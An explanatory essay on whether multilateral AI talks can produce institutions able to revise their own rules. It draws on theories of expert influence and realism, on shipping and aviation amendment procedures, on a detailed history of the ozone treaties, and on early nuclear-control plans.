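# Whether multilateral dialogue on AI can yield adaptive governance institutions

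## How talks become institutions, and how institutions revise their rules

Multilateral dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) is organised, repeated discussion of the technology among three or more governments, often with companies, scientists and civil-society groups taking part. The United Nations now holds such a dialogue every year. A series of AI summits has run since the British government hosted the first in November 2023, and smaller groups of states also hold talks. These meetings have so far mostly produced soft law, meaning principles, codes and declarations that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to comply. Participation is uneven. In 2024 the UN counted only seven states that had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives and a hundred that had joined none, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay by a legal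 scholar who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI.

Whether talks of this kind can yield adaptive institutions is an open question. An adaptive institution is a standing body or agreement with a working procedure for changing its own rules when the evidence or the technology changes. Nearly every treaty has an amendment clause, but many of those clauses hardly ever produce a change, so having one is not enough to make an institution adaptive.

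A dialogue can have four outcomes, which are easily confused. Governments may agree only to hold further talks. They may set up a standing body with a mandate, staff and some money. They may agree on rules, binding or voluntary, for states or companies. Or they may agree on rules and later revise them based on evidence. One outcome need not lead to another. A scientific panel can report for decades without leading to any rules, and a code of conduct can exist with nobody responsible for updating it. Only the last outcome makes an institution adaptive, and it takes years to observe, so a young institution can at most have the means to revise its rules.

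### How talk changes what states will agree to

Governments often enter negotiations about a new technology without knowing what they want from it. A trade ministry can usually estimate what a tariff would cost, but it needs help to work out the consequences of damage to the ozone layer. The political scientist Peter Haas based a theory of expert influence on this lack of knowledge. His *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening essay of a journal volume on the subject, describes "epistemic communities", which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Their members share principled beliefs about why something should be done, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy project.

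Scientists who all trust the scientific method but interpret ambiguous data in opposite ways do not form an epistemic community under Haas's definition. By that standard, AI may not have one yet. Chesterman notes that scientists broadly agree about the problem of climate change, but he sees no such consensus on AI.

Officials turn to experts when they can only partly estimate a problem's consequences, or when their success depends on what other states choose. They ask how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they intervened in it. Along with that explanation, the experts supply a view of what the state's interest is. Officials who are persuaded then press their counterparts in other countries, and where the same network of experts advises several governments, those governments' positions converge. Finally, some of the experts take posts in ministries and international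 secretariats, so their view continues to reach officials after the original alarm has faded.

The volume tested this on trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer, food aid, banking regulation and the economic settlement after the Second World War. Its contributors compared policymakers before and after an expert network became active, and countries with such a network against countries without one. John Ikenberry's study of the postwar settlement found that expert agreement had influence only in areas somewhat removed from political conflict, and Haas concedes that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert advice.

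In *Let's Argue!* (2000), the political scientist Thomas Risse examines what talks add beyond the expert advice that governments can get without negotiating. He distinguishes three ways negotiators use words. When they bargain, they keep their aims fixed and trade demands, promises and threats. When they use rhetoric, they give reasons to persuade others but aren't open to being persuaded themselves. When they argue, they are ready to change their own minds about the facts or about which principle should govern the case. An observer can look for several signs of arguing. Negotiators make the same case to every audience and don't appeal to rank, weak states sometimes win the point, and governments sometimes take positions that go against the interests they arrived with.

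Risse's main example is the negotiation over German unification in 1990. The Soviet leadership first insisted that a united Germany be neutral. In February, US Secretary of State James Baker asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would prefer an independent Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one inside the alliance. Gorbachev did not commit himself. At a summit at the end of May, President Bush argued instead that Germany had a right to choose its own alliance under principles of self-determination that Moscow had already endorsed. Gorbachev agreed at the table, to the visible dismay of his advisers.

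One objection is that the Soviet Union was close to bankrupt and had little choice. Risse answers that it still had 300,000 troops in East Germany and legal rights there as an allied power, and could have made unification very difficult. This shows that the outcome was open, but not that argument settled it. By Risse's own account, the Americans never wavered in their aims, so it was mostly the Soviet side that was open to persuasion. The advisers' dismay also suggests that persuasion is fragile when it has changed one person's mind but the state has yet to follow.

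Two smaller effects of talk probably matter more for technology, and the first is agreement on terms. Unions and employers can bargain over wages while disagreeing about where the economy is heading, but they have to agree on what they are bargaining about and on whether pay should track prices, profits or productivity. States need the same minimum agreement, and talks can stall for years without it. Chesterman attributes much of the slow progress on autonomous weapons to disputes over what the term covers.

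The other is trust. By 1990 Western leaders had been dealing with Gorbachev and his foreign minister for about five years, so each side had some basis for judging whether the other was sincere. Risse also draws on experiments by Elinor Ostrom, who found that people cooperate far more once they can talk face to face, exchange commitments and begin to think of themselves as a group. Trust matters more when nobody can enforce promises, and international bodies rarely can. This is a reason to keep meeting even when a given meeting decides nothing.

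### The view that power does the work

Realists, a school of international-relations theorists, think most of this credits institutions with effects that come from state power. The standard statement is Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). Mearsheimer argues that no authority stands above states, that every state can do others some harm, and that none can be certain what another intends. States therefore watch their relative power and cooperate only within the limits this sets. On this account, institutions are rules that strong states have written to suit themselves. They have no independent effect on conduct and matter "only on the margins", so a summit declaration records what the powerful participants already meant to do.

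Two replies appeared the following year. Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would spend money on expanding institutions that make no difference. John Mearsheimer had argued that American policymakers dislike realism and are blind to its lessons, but this does little to explain such a consistent practice. Ruggie added that American officials after 1945 pursued institutional aims alongside the balance of power, in the UN, NATO and European unification, despite realist opposition. The question about money is a weaker objection than it first seems, however, since a government may fund an institution precisely because it serves aims the government already had.

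Mearsheimer was also writing about war and peace. The realist argument is weak for rules such as how many lifeboats a ship must carry, because agreeing on them does not threaten any state's survival. It is stronger for technologies that bring military or economic advantage, as AI does.

Chesterman applies the argument to AI but changes it to account for the power of private firms. States still hold formidable powers, for instance over markets and the supply of advanced chips, but a few firms decide what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can do, what safeguards it has and when the public gets it. He argues that institutional design cannot be separated from this distribution of power. He adds that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis: the League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN the Second, and the International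 Atomic Energy Agency the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even if that is right, it explains when governments act better than what kind of institutions they build. His own list includes a partial exception, the quick agreement to protect the ozone layer.

The two views differ most clearly in their predictions about when governments revise existing rules. If power alone decides, rules should change when the interests of strong states change. If shared evidence has an independent effect, some rules should change soon after new findings, and some of those changes should go against what a powerful party first wanted.

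### Collingridge's dilemma

Even well-intentioned governments face a timing problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still control it easily but knows too little about its harms to write good rules. By the time the harms are clear, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and control "has become costly and slow".

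People who cite the dilemma usually leave out Collingridge's remedies, and Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that these have had far less attention. He recommended making decisions that people could easily correct once they turned out to be wrong, rather than trying to predict better. He wanted to keep several technical options alive, choose designs that tolerate error, limit how deeply any one technology becomes entrenched, and make experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large plants with specialised infrastructure.

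In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson reviews some forty years of risk regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. He splits it into two conditions, knowledge of the risk and capacity to control it, and asks how each stood in particular cases. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory may still emit a known pollutant, which regulators can deal with whatever the machinery inside. Civil aviation and nuclear power are hard to analyse, but a limited number of competent operators run them and nearly everyone agrees that safety must be strict, so designers can build in several layers of protection without fully understanding every failure. Scientific research is controllable because public agencies pay for much of it and the researchers know one another.

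A case is hard when science identifies a new way that products already on sale cause harm, when the damage depends on how people choose to use a capability, or when one name covers a loose set of techniques. Parson puts AI in the last group. A rule aimed at such a vague target tends to cover the wrong things, and small technical changes can put a technique outside its scope.

Parson's evidence comes mainly from regulation inside the United States and other industrial democracies, where a legislature or agency can impose a rule on those who object. International bodies mostly cannot, so his optimism only partly applies to them. He also admits that a few decades without catastrophe are weak evidence about very rare events. Still, if governments must act before they understand a risk, they need controls they can tighten, loosen or change in scope as they learn more. Parson would give technically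 competent bodies a larger role in making those adjustments, and he accepts that this moves some authority away from democratic ones.

### The devices that let rules change

States ordinarily amend a treaty the same way they made it. Negotiators adopt a new text, each government decides whether to ratify it (formally consent to be bound, often after a vote in parliament), and the change takes effect once enough governments have ratified. Older treaties usually required ratification by two thirds of the parties, so a treaty that succeeded in attracting more members became harder to amend. For example, a treaty that needed 25 ratifications to take effect and later has 120 parties would need 80 to be amended, more than three times the original number.

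When amendments to a treaty need acceptance from enough governments, they can fail to take effect, as happened in shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. Governments then wrote a new convention in 1974 that included all of the amendments. It entered into force on 25 May 1980, according to the shipping-law database i-law, so a safety measure agreed in 1966 took fourteen years to become binding by that route. Governments still supported the measures, since they put them into the new treaty, but ratifying technical changes to ship design was probably never urgent for any of them.

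The 1974 convention dealt with this through tacit acceptance, a rule by which a change binds every member that does not object before a deadline. Under ratification, a government that does nothing counts as refusing. Under tacit acceptance it counts as agreeing. The procedure has these steps:

1. IMO's members adopt an amendment to the technical annex and the organisation sends it to all parties.
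2. A waiting period begins, normally two years. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee may vary it, but not to less than one year.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it counts as accepted, and six months later it binds every party except those that objected.

The shortest possible interval is therefore eighteen months, and IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within eighteen to twenty-four. Individual cases vary more than that. In i-law's list, amendments of June 2015 took effect in July 2017, while four sets adopted between May 2016 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020, more than three and a half years after the earliest was adopted. The shared date suggests that governments chose to introduce the changes together, perhaps so that shipowners would not face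 new rules every few months. Amendments have continued since then, including a duty to report containers lost overboard that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*.

The realist argument bears on the tonnage clause, which lets a few states with very large fleets block a change that most members want. The drafters openly gave them this power, which may be part of why these states accepted the procedure at all.

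Tacit acceptance also covers only most of the technical annex. Changes to the convention's articles, and to the annex's first chapter, bind only the governments that accept them, according to the treaty text in i-law. Any amendment to IMO's own founding treaty still needs the consent of two thirds of the members. The IMO assembly adopted changes to five of that treaty's articles in December 2021, and i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* still listed them as not in force in April 2024. IMO can therefore revise its fire-safety rules in under two years but take far longer to amend its own constitution. States give up their veto over details once they have agreed on the purpose, and keep it elsewhere.

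A new rule does not guarantee that conduct will change. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), for example, cannot enforce its own conventions. The state where a ship is registered does most of the enforcement, with some help from the ports the ship visits.

Civil aviation uses a similar device. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), keeps technical standards in annexes. ICAO's Council, a body of elected member states, adopts or amends an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect after a set period of at least three months unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. Standards are therefore harder to block than in shipping, but they are easier to escape, because a state that finds it impracticable to comply need only notify ICAO of how its practice differs. Airlines and other governments can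 at least see from these notices where the gaps are.

A framework convention is a general treaty that creates a forum and duties to cooperate, and leaves specific obligations to later agreements called protocols. The 1992 climate convention has this form, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emission targets for industrialised countries. States can begin cooperating before they agree on specific obligations, which addresses the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology's effects are still hard to predict. But each protocol is a new treaty that states must ratify separately, and the United States, which joined the climate convention, never ratified Kyoto.

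An adjustment procedure goes further than tacit acceptance but applies to fewer kinds of change. Parties can use it to tighten their existing obligations without each state ratifying the change. Under the ozone treaties, which pioneered the procedure, an adjustment binds even states that voted against it.

Treaties can set dates for reconsidering their rules through review clauses or expiry dates. A review clause obliges the parties to reconsider a treaty at fixed intervals but leaves them free to change nothing. An expiry date is stronger, because the rule lapses unless the parties act to keep it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had elements of both. It provided for a conference every five years if the parties wished, and a decision after twenty-five years on whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, which removed the deadline. The risk of an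 expiry date is that a good rule can lapse through the same inattention that once delayed the ship-safety amendments.

Governments also need a reason to use these procedures, and a scientific assessment panel is meant to supply it. Such a panel is a group of experts whom governments appoint to report regularly on the evidence. In Haas's terms, it gives an expert community permanent access to the negotiators. If there is no amendment procedure, a panel can describe a problem carefully without the rules changing. Governments that have a procedure but no panel are likely to respond to whoever lobbies hardest. Climate policy shows the risk of relying on a panel alone. Chesterman calls the scientific consensus there fairly clear, "and yet action remains difficult".

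Tacit acceptance and adjustment both have a political drawback. IMO points out that ratification gives a state time to pass the necessary laws and meet its constitutional requirements. A government that accepts changes by silence gives up some of that domestic control. Legislatures have tolerated this for lifeboats and radio equipment, but it is much less certain that they would tolerate it for rules on a technology as valuable as AI.

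### Many bodies on one subject

AI is unlikely to get the single institution and rulebook that the discussion has assumed so far. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick (2024) instead expect a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements on one subject with no clear hierarchy among them. Climate change has one, made up of treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks, clubs of large economies and networks of cities. Chesterman notes that scholars have since disputed whether the lack of hierarchy belongs in the definition. Still, that lack causes most of the practical difficulty.

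A regime complex can adapt largely without amendment clauses. When one forum stalls, states can turn to another or start a new body with fewer members. Different forums can try different rules and copy what works. Klein and Patrick think this suits AI, since treaties will be out of reach on many issues for some time and different problems need different participants. They acknowledge that nobody coordinates the whole, so bodies duplicate one another's work and leave gaps. A state that dislikes a rule can look for a more favorable forum, and rivals such as the United States and China may each build their own. They treat cyberspace as a cautionary case, in which discord among the major powers produced extreme fragmentation.

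This kind of flexibility is easy to overrate, because a complex may keep adding bodies without revising any of its existing obligations.

### What to ask of any dialogue

Readers can judge how far a dialogue got by asking who convened it, how it made decisions, what evidence the participants shared and what they created. The choice of convener affects who came, and whether those with real control over the technology, including companies, had any reason to listen. Many international forums work by consensus, under which a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so each state can veto later revisions as well as the first text. The shared evidence shows whether participants were looking at the same problem or only reading prepared positions to each other. A description of what they created should specify whether it was another meeting, a body or a set of rules.

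The last question is whether the rules later changed, and how fast. The useful measure is the time from a new finding or technical development to a binding obligation. As a rough guide, the formal part of that process in shipping takes under two years when the procedure works and fourteen when it does not.

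## The ozone treaties from 1985 to the present

The ozone layer lies mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents because the chemicals are not flammable or toxic and hardly react with anything. Because they hardly react, CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments have negotiated over these chemicals for more than four decades, which is long enough to see whether the rules followed the evidence.

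### From workshops to a treaty

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought experts together in Washington in 1977 to plan research. Treaty talks began in 1982 but soon stalled. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community, whose companies had plenty of unused production capacity, preferred a cap on capacity. Each side was in effect offering what it had already done or could do cheaply.

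The Vienna Convention of March 1985 is a framework convention in which the parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take appropriate measures, which they did not define. It set no limits on any chemical. The diplomats also passed a resolution asking UNEP to hold workshops and then reopen talks on a protocol.

When countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, nobody had published a measurement of severe ozone loss. The case for the treaty rested on models, whose forecasts had been getting milder. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16%, and in 1984 at only 2 to 4%. Two months after the signing, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

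UNEP held its workshops in 1986. The first, in Rome in May, reviewed production figures and costs and settled little. In September a second group met in Leesburg, Virginia, to compare ways of controlling CFCs, and participants could speak without committing their governments. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later credited Leesburg with ending much of the ill feeling left over from 1985. Formal talks resumed that December. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, ran their models on the same assumptions, and found that they largely agreed about which chemicals mattered and what different cuts would achieve, which gave the negotiators one less thing to argue about.

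Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. By then satellites had confirmed the Antarctic ozone hole, but scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, unusual winds or the solar cycle had caused it. Aircraft flying from southern Chile were collecting the decisive measurements during the final negotiations, and the researchers announced their results, which pointed to chlorine, two weeks after the signing. Benedick maintained that the negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside and relied on forecasts of global ozone loss. That is probably true of the formal argument, but the hole probably affected how urgent the matter felt.

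### How the parties revise the rules

The drafters knew that they were setting limits on incomplete evidence, so they required regular reviews. *Article 6*, as reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat (the treaties' permanent UN staff), requires the parties to assess their control measures from 1990 and at least every four years after that. They convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels report within a year of being convened.

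UNEP began setting up the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels in 1988, before the protocol was in force, and the parties approved four of them in 1989, according to the secretariat's archived page *Assessment Panels*. They covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The parties later merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), many of whose members are engineers from the industries concerned. TEAP assesses which uses of ozone-depleting substances could end, by what date and at what cost, which cannot be determined from atmospheric science.

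A full scientific assessment takes years to produce. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) timetable for the 2026 edition starts with a discussion paper in 2024, continues with two drafts and an outside review, and ends with delivery of the full report on 31 December 2026.

The parties can respond to a report through the adjustment procedure only if the treaty already covers the chemical. The secretariat circulates the proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus, and if that fails they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote. In the 1987 text, the two-thirds also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few large consumers could together block a change. The London Amendment of 1990, in the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate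 majorities among developing and developed countries, so neither group could tighten the rules any longer without the support of most of the other.

An adjustment binds every party six months after the UN, the treaty's depositary (official keeper), formally notifies them of it. Unlike in shipping, a government cannot exempt itself by objecting, so if it cannot accept the change, it can only leave the treaty. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a state that holds out knows the others could outvote it, which reduces its bargaining power.

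The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a new chemical. They need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By default, an amendment takes effect once two thirds of the parties, now 132 states, have ratified it, but the main amendments required only 20 ratifications.

### The CFC limits, 1987 to 1996

The original Montreal Protocol froze consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in steps to half that level. The last step would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

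In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already declined over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. By the time of the first formal assessment in 1989, it was clear that halving CFC use would not stop chlorine from building up. The parties tightened the schedule twice.

| Decision | Cuts for developed countries, from the 1986 level | Adopted | Binding from |
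|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| London adjustment | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | June 1990 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen adjustment | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | November 1992 | September 1993 |

A developed country that had agreed in 1987 only to halve its use of CFCs was legally required to stop using them by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. No parliament had to vote on either of the two adjustments that tightened the requirement.

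The formal process of bringing adjustments to the Montreal Protocol into force was fast. The London adjustments took just over eight months from adoption to legal force, based on the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments took ten months, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and a set adopted in December 1995 took eight, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Under the treaty, adjustments take effect six months after the formal notice is sent, and sending it evidently took another two to four months.

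A binding phase-out, however, came three years after the Trends Panel's finding. Assessment and negotiation took most of that time, and no voting rule can shorten either by much.

### The Kigali Amendment

Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, mainly because of the protocol's phase-outs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The protocol did not cover HFCs, so the parties had to amend it.

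The parties negotiated for seven years and adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It took effect on 1 January 2019, a date the negotiators had chosen in advance, and the required twentieth ratification came more than a year before then. The more serious difference is that an amendment, unlike an adjustment, binds only the parties that ratify it. The US Senate gave its consent only in September 2022. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the other 22 still had no duty to limit HFCs.

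Under the Kigali Amendment, countries must cut HFCs by 80 to 85%, with final deadlines ranging from 2036 for developed countries to 2047 for the last group of developing ones. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the secretariat's figures. The parties therefore corrected a harmful side effect of their own earlier decisions, though this took them much longer than tightening the CFC limits had.

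### Money, trade and compliance

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both expected to need millions of refrigerators, and both objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. The protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, the parties added the Multilateral Fund, which uses contributions from developed countries to cover developing countries' extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. An Executive Committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries runs the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects.

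The parties renew the fund every three years, based on an estimate from TEAP. For 2027 to 2029, the panel estimated the need at 1.23 to 1.69 billion dollars, according to allAfrica. In November 2026 the parties agreed on 695 million, little more than half the lower figure, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that 335 million of it was unspent money carried over from earlier years. The secretariat calls the package adequate. The carry-over suggests that countries had been slow to use earlier funding, but the gap is wide, and the parties follow their experts less closely on money than they did on CFCs.

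The protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined, unless they show that they comply anyway. A country outside the treaty could not import CFCs from members or, from 1993, sell members listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. This made it unattractive to stay out and profit from other countries' restraint. Because almost every state has joined, the parties have seldom had to use the ban, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the fund.

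A party that misses its targets comes before an Implementation Committee of ten states. The secretariat, another party or the country itself can refer the case. The committee usually recommends a plan with dates, often with financial help, and the full meeting of the parties can issue a caution or suspend the country's treaty privileges. In the hardest early case, Russia announced in 1995 that it could not end CFC production on time. Over Russian objections, the parties tied international aid to a timetable and to limits on Russian exports. Russia closed its last CFC plants around the end of 2000. The procedure is still in regular use. The parties adopted nine decisions under it in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks.

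### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The ozone treaties depend on what governments report about themselves, and in 2018 it emerged that the reports were incomplete. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, after 2010, so the amount in the air should have been falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues showed that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily account for the change. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

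Two separate investigations then narrowed the search. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers that summer, and 18 companies confirmed that they were using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues published an analysis of air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. They combined pollution spikes with wind records and traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but there were too few stations in the right places to detect it.

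The Chinese government inspected factories, prosecuted some producers and promised more monitoring. The parties asked their panels for further analysis and pressed for action, but did not formally find China in breach. Global CFC-11 emissions fell sharply in 2018 and 2019, back to about their level before the rise. The modelling study *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the damage up to then had been very small. It estimated that recovery would be delayed by about two years if most of the gas had gone into foam and had yet to leak out, and production took another ten years to end.

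The episode was a success for verification (checking by someone other than the party concerned), as is often said, but it also took a good deal of luck. The treaty had no inspectors. Scientists ran the stations for research, and two of the stations happened to be downwind of the source. The rise had been under way for some six years before a paper reported it.

The parties have not fixed this weakness. Measured levels of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, imply higher emissions than countries report, and the parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging voluntary data sharing and asking for more analysis. At the same meeting, they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, which are needed mostly in the global South. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had warned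 two months earlier that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

### The state of the ozone layer

The 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

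The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and notes that ozone inside the hole was less depleted than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

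Chemicals that the treaty exempts are a larger worry. The drafters exempted ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the ingredients for making other products, because they expected use to decline and only about 0.5% to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. They estimate that this will delay mid-latitude recovery by seven years, to about 2073. Their baseline of 2066 is much later than the 2040 in the 2022 assessment, so the two must define recovery differently, and only the length of the delay is safe to carry over. Dichloromethane, an industrial solvent that the protocol does not control, could delay Antarctic recovery by about five years if emissions stay at their 2019 level, according to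 *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*.

### Why the treaties worked

The small number of CFC producers must have helped governments reach an agreement, and it is a common explanation for why they did. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of industrial countries made most of the rest, so the negotiations could include nearly everyone who mattered. But there were just as few producers in 1977, when governments agreed only on research, so this cannot explain why they acted ten years later. The explanation does fit the CFC-11 case, where the rule-breakers were small, hidden and numerous.

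The availability of substitutes explains less than it seems to, because many uses had none on the market in 1987. DuPont had largely stopped developing them around 1980, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created the demand. Edward Parson argues in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panels were central to what followed. Engineers from competing firms pooled what they knew, found that they could replace CFCs sooner and more cheaply than anyone had expected, and reported this to the parties. The parties tightened the limits, which gave firms more reason to look for replacements. If Parson is right, substitutes were partly a result of the treaty.

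American leadership is a better-supported explanation. The United States pushed for cuts of up to 95%, while Europe wanted little more than a freeze. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States 21 billion dollars, and that even unilateral cuts would bring it benefits of well over a trillion, chiefly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those numbers, the United States did not need other countries to persuade it, and a realist can fairly say that a powerful state got a treaty it wanted.

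That account explains events after 1987 less well. Britain, which had been among the most reluctant governments in the European Community, changed sides after the findings of 1988, and in March 1989 the Community's ministers agreed to end CFC use by 2000. In 1990 the United States dropped its opposition to new money for the Multilateral Fund weeks before the London meeting. So powerful parties did accept rules they had first resisted, and Britain did so soon after new evidence.

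Critics of this reading point to industry's commercial interests. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought DuPont only about 2% of its revenue, and the company stood to earn more from patented substitutes. This argument does not easily explain the events of March 1988. On 4 March DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its commercial interests had not changed in those three weeks. Those interests probably made it much easier for DuPont to accept the panel's finding, and a company with no substitute to sell might have gone on disputing it.

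The role of treaty design is easiest to judge by what the parties have since done with the same procedures. They could regulate feedstocks, but they failed to agree on the subject in November 2025. Nitrous oxide also depletes ozone, and it comes largely from soil fertilised by farmers all over the world. Fertiliser has no simple replacement, and no large company would gain from a limit. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels for more information about the gas and withdrew the proposal immediately after presenting it, but delegates still had a heated debate about it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The parties could use the panels and the amendment procedure for nitrous oxide as they did for HFCs. Good procedures helped willing governments act quickly on CFCs, but have not made governments willing to limit feedstocks or nitrous oxide.

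## International control of nuclear energy and the IAEA's safeguards

Unlike the ozone treaties, which started with almost no obligations and grew, nuclear diplomacy started with a detailed plan for a powerful international body. Governments could not agree on the plan. Eleven years later they set up a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has since expanded its inspections several times.

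### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department appointed five consultants to work out how to prevent the use of atomic energy in weapons. David Lilienthal, who ran the federal development agency for the Tennessee Valley, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied its central idea. The group produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who supervised the work. The report rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to check that nobody made them.

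Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. The consultants cited an estimate that one plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They doubted that able scientists would want a career spent looking for cheating. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind and eventually be unable to recognise a factory that used a new process.

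The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made material usable in bombs, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including running small research reactors and producing isotopes for medicine. Inspection would be much easier because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a warning sign and nobody would have to prove what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles across countries to keep a strategic balance among them.

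International control of nuclear energy was conceivable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), suggest that advanced chips could be a similar bottleneck, though critics doubt that the comparison holds.

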